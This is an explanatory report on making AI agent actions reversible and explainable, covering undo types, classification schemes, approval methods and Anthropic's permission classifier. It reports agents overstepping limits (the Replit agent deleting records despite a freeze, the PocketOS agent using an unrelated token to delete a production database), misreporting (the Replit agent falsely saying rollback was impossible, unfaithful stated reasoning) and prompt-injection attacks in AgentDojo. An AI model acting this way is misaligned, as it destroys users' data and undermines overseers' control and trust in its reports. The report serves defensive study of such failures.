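# Reversible and Decomposable Decisions in AI Agents

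## What there is to undo and to explain in an agent's decision

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and manage records. An agent's bad choice may have moved money or deleted a file before anyone looks at it, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. People who review agents therefore want their decisions to be reversible and decomposable. A decision is reversible if someone can withdraw it before it takes effect or undo it afterwards. It is decomposable if someone can break it into steps and accurately explain what produced it.

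A decision that can be undone cannot always be explained, and vice versa. For example, a shop can cancel a payment without knowing why its agent made it, and it can fully explain an email that it can no longer take back. Undoing and explaining both depend heavily on the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The model only produces text, while the harness builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps the records.

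### One decision, from input to result

In an invented example, a refund agent at an online shop has four tools that let it read an order, edit the order record, issue a refund and email the customer. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid.

The harness assembles an input from the shop's refund policy, descriptions of the four tools, the customer's message and the results of any earlier steps, such as looking up the order. The model then writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, which is that the policy covers damage reported within 30 days and delivery was nine days ago, so a refund is due. Next it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives the details (issue a refund, this order number, £40). Nothing has happened outside the harness yet. The harness may first check the request using a fixed rule against refunds above £100,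 a second model, or an employee who clicks to approve. Then it sends the request to the payment company with the shop's credentials, and the money moves. The harness adds the payment company's reply to the model's input and the loop starts again, perhaps with an email to the customer. The whole sequence, from the first input to the last result, is called a run.

| Stage | What someone can still withdraw or restore | What someone can inspect |
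|---|---|---|
| Input assembled | Everything; the harness can rebuild the input | The exact text that the model received |
| Reasoning text | The text; the harness can discard it and run the model again | The model's stated reasons |
| Proposed tool call | The proposal; the harness can drop or amend it | The tool, the order number, the amount |
| Check | The proposal, for as long as the check holds it | The rule or person that let it through, and what that person saw |
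| Execution | Very little, unless the payment company allows cancellation | The request as sent, its time, the credentials behind it |
| Effect on the world | The order record, from a saved copy; the money, by a new payment; nothing that the customer has already read | The shop's and the bank's own records |
| Result read back | The model's input, which the harness can cut back to an earlier step | The reply that the model received, and whether it matches the effect |

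The last two rows don't always match. If the payment company's reply gets lost, the model reads an error message even though the customer has her £40. Given that message, a second refund is a sensible next step, and a reviewer who studied only the model's reasoning would find nothing wrong with it.

### Withdrawing, restoring and compensating

"Undo" is a loose word for three operations that need different things.

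Withdrawing a proposal means stopping a tool call before it executes, which causes only some delay. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), the consultant CJ Combs describes a scheduling agent that linked a sales team's calendars to its customer records and could book a meeting with the wrong person. He added a step that shows the user the proposed meeting and asks them to confirm it.

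Restoring a state means returning to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of it. The agent state is what the agent holds in its context and memory, and the harness can restore it by restoring the data. The world state is everything outside the agent that its actions change, and restoring the agent state leaves it as it is. If a shop's agent refunds a customer £40 and the shop then rolls the agent back to the step before the payment, the customer keeps the money and the agent loses its only record of having paid her. The rollback can make things worse, because the agent may pay her again.

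Compensating means taking a new action to offset an old one, as when the shop charges the customer again for a refund that it should not have made. The charge may fail, or it may incur a fee and lose some of the customer's goodwill. Devvret Rishi, a manager at the data-security company Rubrik, told IT Brew that his firm's "rewind" product can roll back an agent's changes to files, databases and configurations, but that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own control are harder to undo. They are harder because restoring anything requires a saved copy of it and authority over it. The shop has both for its order table but neither for a customer's bank account or her memory of an email.

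The refund agent's tools cover all four classes of action. Reading an order is read-only because it changes nothing. Editing the order record is reversible if someone kept the old version. A refund is compensable. An email that discloses another customer's address is irreversible because it has no inverse and no acceptable compensation. Real tools are harder to classify because the class of an action often depends on the circumstances of the call.

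### The record, the stated reasoning and the computation

A request to explain the refund is just as ambiguous. It may be a request for the record of the run, meaning the inputs, tool calls, approvals, results and times that the harness saved as they occurred. Ordinary software writes this record, so it is as trustworthy as any well-kept log. It can establish what the agent did and what information it had, but it doesn't include the reason the model chose a refund over, say, a replacement kettle.

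To explain an agent's decision, most people turn to the model's stated reasoning, either the chain of thought that came before the action or an answer to a question asked afterwards. This material needs care because it reads like an explanation. The choice itself took place in the model's internal computation, the billions of arithmetic operations behind each word. Those operations consist of unlabeled numbers that only someone with access to the model's internals can examine, and a shop that rents its model over the internet usually lacks that access.

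An explanation is plausible if its reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names the actual causes of the decision. A plausible explanation may or may not be faithful. Suppose the customer with the cracked lid also mentioned that she reviews kitchen goods for a large audience. The agent's reasoning text cites the 30-day damage rule but not her audience. The rule does apply, so any manager would accept the explanation.

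A reviewer could test whether the stated reasoning is also faithful by rerunning the recorded decision without the remark about the audience, a method called counterfactual replay. If the refunds stop, the remark was a cause that the stated reasoning left out. The reviewer could also remove the cracked lid and keep the remark. If the refunds continue, the stated reason had no effect on the decision. Each test would need several reruns, because a model's output is usually partly random and the same input can lead to different decisions. In experiments, stated reasoning has passed some tests of this kind and failed others.

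### Replit, July 2025

Two incidents show how these distinctions apply in practice. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming platform. He described what he wanted and the agent wrote the code. At the time, Replit used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised.

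He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. By SaaStr's count, he repeated such instructions eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty, and deleted 1,206 executive records and 1,196 company profiles. The freeze existed only as text in the model's input, and according to SaaStr, Replit's architecture had no means of enforcing one.

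When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. This was false. In posts of 18 July, which LatestLY (2025) reproduced, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) wrote that he recovered the data manually, while a Replit spokesman, in an email to IT Brew, credited the platform's checkpoints. The two versions are compatible if Lemkin started the rollback himself. The spokesman said that the agent had "hallucinated" that a rollback was impossible, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that it had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, as TechTarget reported.

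The deletion was reversible, but it nearly became permanent because the person with the authority to reverse it relied on the agent's account of what was possible. Replit responded by separating development from production databases, improving its restore function and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and even then restores only the development database. Restoring the production database takes a separate procedure.

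### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI code editor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine coding task for the company in staging. Staging is a copy of a system that developers use for tests. The fullest account of what happened is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day.

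The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, one command to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the nine-second deletion erased them too.

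Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also authorised deletions. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and confirms the command. A user who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but the programming interface that the agent called ran the deletion at once and offered no undo. Whether the action was reversible thus depended on how the request was made. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

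Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing tokens restricted to one workspace or one project, but he concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Cursor's own instructions and PocketOS's project rules forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but these were again sentences in the model's input. The two men agree that the harness had no rule and Railway had no confirmation step that could have stopped the proposed call before it ran.

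Published accounts conflict on how much data PocketOS recovered. In a post written more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old. He had restored from it and was rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the loss of those three months as permanent, and Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover them. Neither article mentions the later recovery. According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, Railway's chief executive restored the data on the Sunday evening from a further set of "disaster backups" at another site. Crane announced the recovery in an update of 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their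 data* (2026) describes it as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data".

The Deep Dive reports both that the data was restored and that a three-month gap remains. Crane's first post described the same gap, so that detail may be outdated, and the recovery was probably complete or nearly so. But the claim that "all" the data was recovered comes from Railway, which has an interest in saying so, and none of these accounts cites an independent check of the restored data.

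The rescue also depended on copies that Crane had not known about and could not reach himself. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, later cited the PocketOS case while pressing the company for the same favour in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. An undo that only the supplier can perform is useful, but a customer can hardly rely on it.

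The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's reply when he asked it, after the deletion, why it had done it. The agent listed the principles it had violated, including "I guessed instead of verifying", and said that it had run a destructive action without being asked and had not read Railway's documentation. The model generated this reply from an input that now contained the deletion, the rules against it and a question asking why. A contrite list of broken rules is a likely continuation of that input, whatever had produced the command, so the reply is not a record of why the agent ran it, although Crane presented it as the agent "on the record".

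Parts of the list can be checked. The record of the run would show whether the agent had opened the documentation, but not whether it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* sensibly advised caution about details that came from the chatbot itself, and the Replit incident shows why. After that deletion, the agent said that it had panicked and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin could test only the claim about the rollback, which was wrong.

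### Legal requirements

European law requires some reversibility and some explanation, though not of every agent. For systems classed as high-risk, the EU AI Act of 2024 requires automatic logging of events (Article 12) and a design that lets a human overseer disregard, override or reverse the system's output (Article 14). Reversing an output does not necessarily undo its effects. Article 86 entitles people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the logging and oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but its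 practical force is open to argument until the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which the Omnibus also postponed, take effect. An ordinary shop's refund agent would probably fall outside all these requirements. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, reaches further because it covers significant automated decisions in any sector. In case C-203/22, summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which is close to requiring that the explanation be faithful. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could help. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, and nor, as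 Mondaq reports from paragraph 59 of the judgment, would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person receiving it.

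## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Holding back an agent's risky calls, or preparing an undo for them, first requires an inventory of what its tools do. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, recommend that each entry name the state the tool changes, the saved information that could restore it, who has the authority to restore it, the recovery action, and the conditions under which that action works. For the refund agent's tool for editing order records, the entry might state that the tool changes one row of the shop's order table, that the shop keeps old versions for 30 days, that the agent's own credentials can write an old version back, and that this works until the warehouse ships the order. A label such as "reversible" summarises such an entry. Researchers have proposed several sets of labels, which classify some very common actions differently.

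### Four classes and a ratio

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. It sorts actions into the four classes that the refund agent's tools illustrated and defines each one exactly. The classes resemble an idea from database research. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into steps and pairing each step with another that offsets it.

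- A read-only action leaves the world state unchanged. Reading a file and querying a database are examples.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. Performing the action and then its inverse leaves the world state as it was, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some further action leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the new instructions. An agent can send a correction after an email, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
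- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. The examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

Zhai and colleagues call the read-only class "idempotent", which is slightly confusing because the word normally describes any action that has no further effect when repeated. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent in that sense, but it changes the order table.

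From these classes they compute a reversibility ratio for each task:

ratio = (read-only tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

Two of the refund agent's four tools count towards the ratio, the one that reads orders and the one that edits their records, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The measure's main attraction is that the shop can calculate it before the agent has run. But the ratio gives every tool the same weight. If the shop added a tool for looking up its refund policy, the ratio would rise to 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, even though the agent could refund the wrong customer just as easily.

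### Five levels and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five levels by how reversible they are, from R0 to R4. An R0 call changes nothing outside the agent. After an R1 call, the old state can be restored exactly. After an R2 call, a known further action can restore an accepted equivalent of the old state with bounded effort. Recovery from an R3 call needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. R3 also includes changes to access rights, credentials and service availability. R4 covers disclosure, unrecoverable destruction and any other effect that nobody can recall or compensate for. A call with several effects gets the level of its worst one. An unknown tool gets R4 unless its supplier has provided trusted information about it.

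To count as R1, a call must meet three conditions:

1. Someone has recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
2. The actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup alone meets only the first condition. For Crane, who could not restore Railway's off-site backups himself, the PocketOS deletion was at best R3, even though the data still existed. The level therefore depends on the call, the actor making it, and the environment.

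Waghmare and Sufi's scheme also leaves out malfunctions. It assumes that the call succeeds as requested, so the refund tool's label doesn't reflect the risk of a double refund after a lost reply.

The two schemes classify the refund agent's tools as follows.

| Tool | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Read-only | R0 |
| Edit the order record | Reversible, if the shop kept the old version | R1, if the agent can also write the old version back and no outsider has seen or acted on the new one |
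| Issue a refund | Compensable, if the shop can charge the customer again | R2, if the shop may make that charge at a known cost; R3, if it has to ask her first |
| Email the customer | Compensable, by a correction | R4 |

The entry for refunds depends on interpretation. Zhai and colleagues treat payments as irreversible in their test tasks, but a refund that the shop can charge back fits their definition of compensable. The ratio is 0.5 either way, because neither class counts towards it.

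### Why the schemes disagree about email

Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Waghmare and Sufi think that an agent can unsend an email that someone has read, but they disagree about whose view decides whether the remaining effect is acceptable. Zhai and colleagues judge the outcome by the user's new instructions. In one of their test runs, the user decides on an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner, and a second message corrects the plan to the user's satisfaction. Waghmare and Sufi judge by what outsiders now know, which no later message can remove. They class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

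Other work also differs on how to classify sent messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification as an action that a cancellation message can compensate for. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

No single label suits the email tool, because a follow-up email can correct a wrong delivery date but cannot undo the disclosure of another customer's address. R4 is the better default for deciding whether a person should read a message before it is sent, because the shop does not know in advance what the agent will write. After the message is sent, "compensable" is more useful because it signals that the agent can still do something worthwhile.

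Waghmare and Sufi's rule can class two actions differently even when they disclose the same information. If an agent moves a calendar entry and the calendar automatically notifies the guests, they class the call by whether someone can restore the entry. An email telling the guests the same thing would have been R4. They concede that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

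### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their levels to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. R4 accounts for 21.5% of all the tools and more than half of the 203 that change anything. Waghmare and Sufi drafted and audited the registry with AI assistance and describe its labels as draft judgments.

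MCP already lets a tool's supplier attach hints, such as that the tool is read-only, destructive or "open-world" (it deals with outside systems). Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their levels and could compare 481 tools with the registry. The hints gave a different level for 118 of them (24.5%), stricter in 85 cases and laxer in 33. Ten tools that the registry labels R4 carried a read-only hint. Some mismatch was inevitable because the hints cannot express compensation, so all 13 comparable R2 tools got a different level.

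These differences would change what an agent may do alone. If a harness required a person to approve every call at R2 or above, using the hints instead of the registry would remove the approval step for 20 tools and add it for 41. This doesn't show that the hints are wrong, since the registry may have errors for any of these tools. Under the MCP specification, users should not trust hints unless they trust the source.

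Sufi then checked the registry by reviewing 150 tools with AI assistance, and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and lower for six. The review was far from independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors and he approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. At least one suggestion was clearly wrong. The AI proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore decline to treat 50.7% as an accuracy rate, or as proof that the levels are unsound.

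Agreement also varied widely by level. The review confirmed 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels, but only one of 31 R1 labels. It moved 15 of those R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, hard cases were more common in it than among tools in general. Weighting each level by its actual size would raise overall agreement to about 74%. People who build such an inventory can probably expect to agree on which tools only read and on most of the plainly irreversible ones. But they need evidence for the claim that an action can be undone exactly, because an agent's freedom to act without approval usually rests on it.

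### Counting tools and counting calls

Anthropic's estimate looks far more reassuring than the registry. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API and had its model Claude classify them. Only 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

The registry figure counts each tool once, however often agents use it, whereas Anthropic counted calls, and agents tend to read a lot before they change anything. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 calls in a day, of which 700 read orders, 150 edit records, 100 issue refunds and 50 send emails. Half of its tools are compensable or irreversible, but those tools account for only 15% of its calls.

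Anthropic's 0.8% figure also has weaknesses. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where long runs of small file edits add many harmless calls to the total. A business whose agent writes to customers all day should expect a much higher share. Anthropic also could not check the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, and it could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

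The distinction between tools and calls also undermines Zhai and colleagues' formal claim that in a run of *n* actions, the expected number of compensable or irreversible actions is at least (1 − ratio) × *n*. This holds if the agent uses all its tools equally often. In general, the expected number is *n* multiplied by the share of calls that are compensable or irreversible, which a list of tools does not show. If an agent with a ratio of 0.5 makes six calls, all to read orders, it has taken no compensable or irreversible actions, but the formula gives a minimum of three.

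Their own experiment also contradicts the claim. In the indoor dinner run, which had a ratio of 0.25, the agent took nine steps before the user intervened. Eight were read-only or reversible and one was compensable, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.75 × 9, or 6.75, costly steps. A single run cannot refute a claim about averages, but this one was typical by design, because Zhai and colleagues built every test task so that the first costly action comes at step nine. The complete 15-step plan for this task also has only seven costly steps, fewer than the formula's minimum of 11.25.

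A narrower result in the same paper still holds because it follows from the definitions. If an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, someone has to compensate for it, however good the model is. If the conflicting action was irreversible, the agent can no longer fully satisfy the new instructions. The ratio is still a quick way to describe a set of tools, but a company that wants to know how many compensable or irreversible actions to expect should count the calls in its logs.

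### Searching for an inverse before the call

A system can give each tool a fixed label, or it can look for a way to undo each call when the agent proposes it. The second approach is an older idea from automated planning. In STRIPS, a classical planning formalism, a state is a set of facts, and an action adds some facts and removes others. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Undoing an action may therefore take several steps, and the same action may be reversible in one state but not in another.

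Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error, treated reversibility as something to be learned. In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents together with a reset policy, which kept them from entering states they could not reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues penalised agents for side effects that made other states harder to reach, and Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to estimate reversibility from the order in which events usually occur. These methods need plenty of experience, which is hard to get for actions such as deleting a company's database.

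Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply the planning idea to language-model agents. Someone who knows the domain first writes down how each tool's effects relate to those of other tools. Before a call that would change something, the software looks through these rules for a sequence that would undo it, and checks the conditions of each step against the current database. It then scores every step from 0 to 1:

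- An exact inverse scores *w*, the rule author's confidence in the rule.
- An action that can undo itself under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for a fee or another lasting cost.
- An action that uses something up for good, or that sends something to the outside world, scores 0.

POLAR gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the shop's rules list a new charge as compensation for a refund, with a confidence of 0.95. If the loss is 0.10, the score is 0.855 and the refund goes ahead, but a loss of 0.20 lowers the score to 0.76 and POLAR blocks the refund. An email scores 0 regardless of its content.

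Each approved call comes with a proposed recovery path that a reviewer can read, and each blocked call comes with the reason it was blocked. POLAR does not test the path by simulating the state after the call or carrying out the recovery, so a mistaken rule can produce a convincing path that fails.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with six models in three domains. The mean task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two strongest models scored lower. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects in the outside world, although a customer may have asked for exactly those actions.

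It is also unclear whether the search itself produced the gains. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR restricted to exact inverses refused nearly every call that would change anything. That version gained 0.087 on one model, about the same as the full version's 0.080 in the same series of tests. A weak agent may score better simply because something stops it from making changes. The benchmark does not record whether the blocked calls would have caused harm, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that POLAR works better than a crude blocker.

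### How labels go wrong

A tool's label can be right in one setting and wrong in another. For example, a user could reverse the deletion of the PocketOS volume through only one of Railway's two routes. Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists a commit in Git, the version-control program, as R1 because a developer can undo it. But when they undid a commit that completed a merge, the documented method restored the files and lost the record of the merge in progress. In their browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

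Whether a call can be undone depends on its arguments as much as on the system it acts on. A general database tool will accept both a query that reads one row and a command that deletes a table. Checking that a query starts with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading, doesn't guarantee that it only reads, because it can call a function that writes. Waghmare and Sufi therefore label each tool by its broadest effect and add rules that lower the level for narrow, recognised forms of the call. Their software applied these rules as expected in all 738 checks. However, the expected answers came from the rules themselves, so the checks can detect programming errors but not bad rules.

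Sometimes the harm comes from several calls together rather than from any one of them. Fetching a web page is normally read-only, but if the agent has just read a customer's record, the web address it requests can carry her details to whoever runs the site. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software can raise to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved every destination. They tested this rule on recorded runs. Repetition can have a similar effect. One mistaken £40 refund has a known and bounded cost, but an agent stuck in a loop can issue thousands of them, each with the same R2 label, and the shop may never recover most of the money.

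## Stopping a decision before it takes effect

If a shop knows which of its agent's actions it cannot undo, it can have the harness hold those actions until a person or another program has checked them. The methods differ mainly in what the reviewer checks: a finished email, a forecast of the action's effect, an edited copy, a plan or a single tool call.

### Drafts and delayed sending

The simplest method is to replace the tool that sends emails with one that saves drafts. An employee reads the exact text that the customer would receive and decides whether to send it. This suits the refund agent's emails, because another customer's address is easy to spot. Reviewing drafts takes employees' time and makes customers wait. Plausible errors, such as a wrong delivery date, will still get through.

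Delayed sending requires less attention. The harness holds each email in an outbox for, say, ten minutes and sends it unless someone objects. The delay only helps if someone looks in time. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives a customer a fair chance to notice a mistake, but few people will notice a wrong email in ten minutes unless something prompts them to check.

Some companies require human approval for an agent's messages even when they supervise little else it does. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how customers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set up the agent so that it could not approve its own emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks each code review the agent writes for his colleagues before it goes out. Anthropic published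 these accounts to promote its product, so they don't indicate how common the practice is.

### Dry runs and working copies

A dry run calculates what an action would change without changing it. A file-editing tool can return the lines it would replace, and a database can carry out a deletion provisionally, count the affected rows and then reverse it. A developer who expected to delete three rows will notice a count of 3,000. The tool has to support dry runs, and they make each action take longer. Waghmare and Sufi tried two file-edit previews and found that both left the file intact. This suggests that the previews were harmless, but it doesn't show that they predicted the real edit correctly.

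An agent can also work on a copy. The reviewer then reads the differences between the copy and the original and decides whether to merge them. Programmers do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking because people can review those edits through version control. The Nuro engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m. and had only three pull requests to review in the morning.

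Those reviews can be long, and someone has to reconcile the copy with the original if both have changed. The difference also covers only the files in the copy, not data the agent uploaded or commands it sent to other systems. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted the production volume, so a copy offers real protection only if the agent has no credentials that work outside it.

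### Approving plans and approving calls

An agent can list its intended steps and wait for a person to approve them all at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. People apparently read plans more carefully, although many plan rejections may reflect a preference for a different design rather than a danger they spotted.

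Plans take a few minutes to read, but they leave out details. In one incident from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. A plan containing the same phrase would have been just as ambiguous. Approving a plan also doesn't restrict the agent unless the harness checks each later call against it.

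Approving calls one at a time shows the reviewer the exact command just before it runs, but it interrupts people far more often. Users approve 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to the August 2026 announcement. Neither figure proves carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. A better sign of fatigue is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

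### How many dangerous commands people catch

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, since only the displayed text had changed.

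The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to block each call, stopped 937 of them (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, which it was about to make the default for most subscribers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate for this study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, the gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

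The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, so a routine human check on top of the classifier would have added very little.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits.

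### How the classifier works and what it misses

Claude Code lets read-only tools and edits inside the project run without consulting the classifier. For other calls, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the reasoning so that it cannot sway the classifier toward approval, and the results because they may contain text that an attacker planted. But this means the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

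A first pass answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second pass reasons about the call before deciding. The agent receives the reason for any block and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

In tests reported in Anthropic's engineering post, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The two passes together blocked only 0.4%, but they had a higher miss rate. The company also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what its user authorised, and the full system failed to block 17% of them. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

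In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, but the user who gave the instruction usually knows what they meant.

The classifier also misses some deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

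Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study that produced the 13.6% result did not measure this kind of review, in which someone knows that a particular call is risky and checks it on purpose. That person is in a different position from a tester who has already seen dozens of prompts that day.

### A second model that looks for mistakes

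A second model can check each step for errors as well as for danger. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GA-Rollback, in which a "generator" model acts and an "assistant" model reviews each action and its result. When the assistant finds an error, the software returns the run to the step before the error and gives the generator the assistant's comments. In one simulated shopping task, the assistant found that the chosen projector did not meet the user's request for "high performance", and the generator went back and picked another.

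Bad advice can make things worse, so the software ignores the assistant's low-confidence comments, with confidence measured by the average probability the assistant assigned to its own words. It also allows at most six rollbacks per task.

With Qwen2.5-14B in both roles, success rose from 5.4% to 17.2% on arithmetic puzzles and from 34.0% to 41.2% on shopping tasks. With the same generator, success on the puzzles was 6.8% with the smallest assistant and 19.4% with the largest. The average shopping task used 34,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of 5,400, and took 116 seconds instead of 22. In a separate test on 200 shopping tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 32% with GA-Rollback and 31% without it, and its average task score fell. The extra tokens and time may therefore help little when the model is already stronger.

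In GA-Rollback, the assistant reads the result of an action that has already run, so it cannot stop a decision before it takes effect. To go back, the software resets the simulated environment and repeats all the earlier actions. If the refund agent worked this way, returning to its fifth step would repeat any refund it had issued in the first four. A harness could instead show the assistant each proposed action before running it, but the assistant would then lack the result, which often reveals the mistake. Li and colleagues have not tested the method on code generation or other kinds of tool use.

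### Replaying approval rules on recorded runs

A fixed rule can determine which calls need approval without using a model. Waghmare and Sufi have a rule that raises a call to R4 if the call could send data out and the agent has already read some data. They tested it on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from τ²-bench and AgentDojo, a set of tests in which instructions are planted in tool results to hijack an agent. For each recorded call, their software worked out whether the rule would have required a person's approval.

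The rule would have raised a prompt before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could trace to a particular call. A simpler read/write rule would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have raised 1,904 prompts, only nine more than the simpler one. All 11 additional attacks were covered because the stricter rule treated fetching a web page as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated it as an ordinary read, the number of attacks covered fell to 18.

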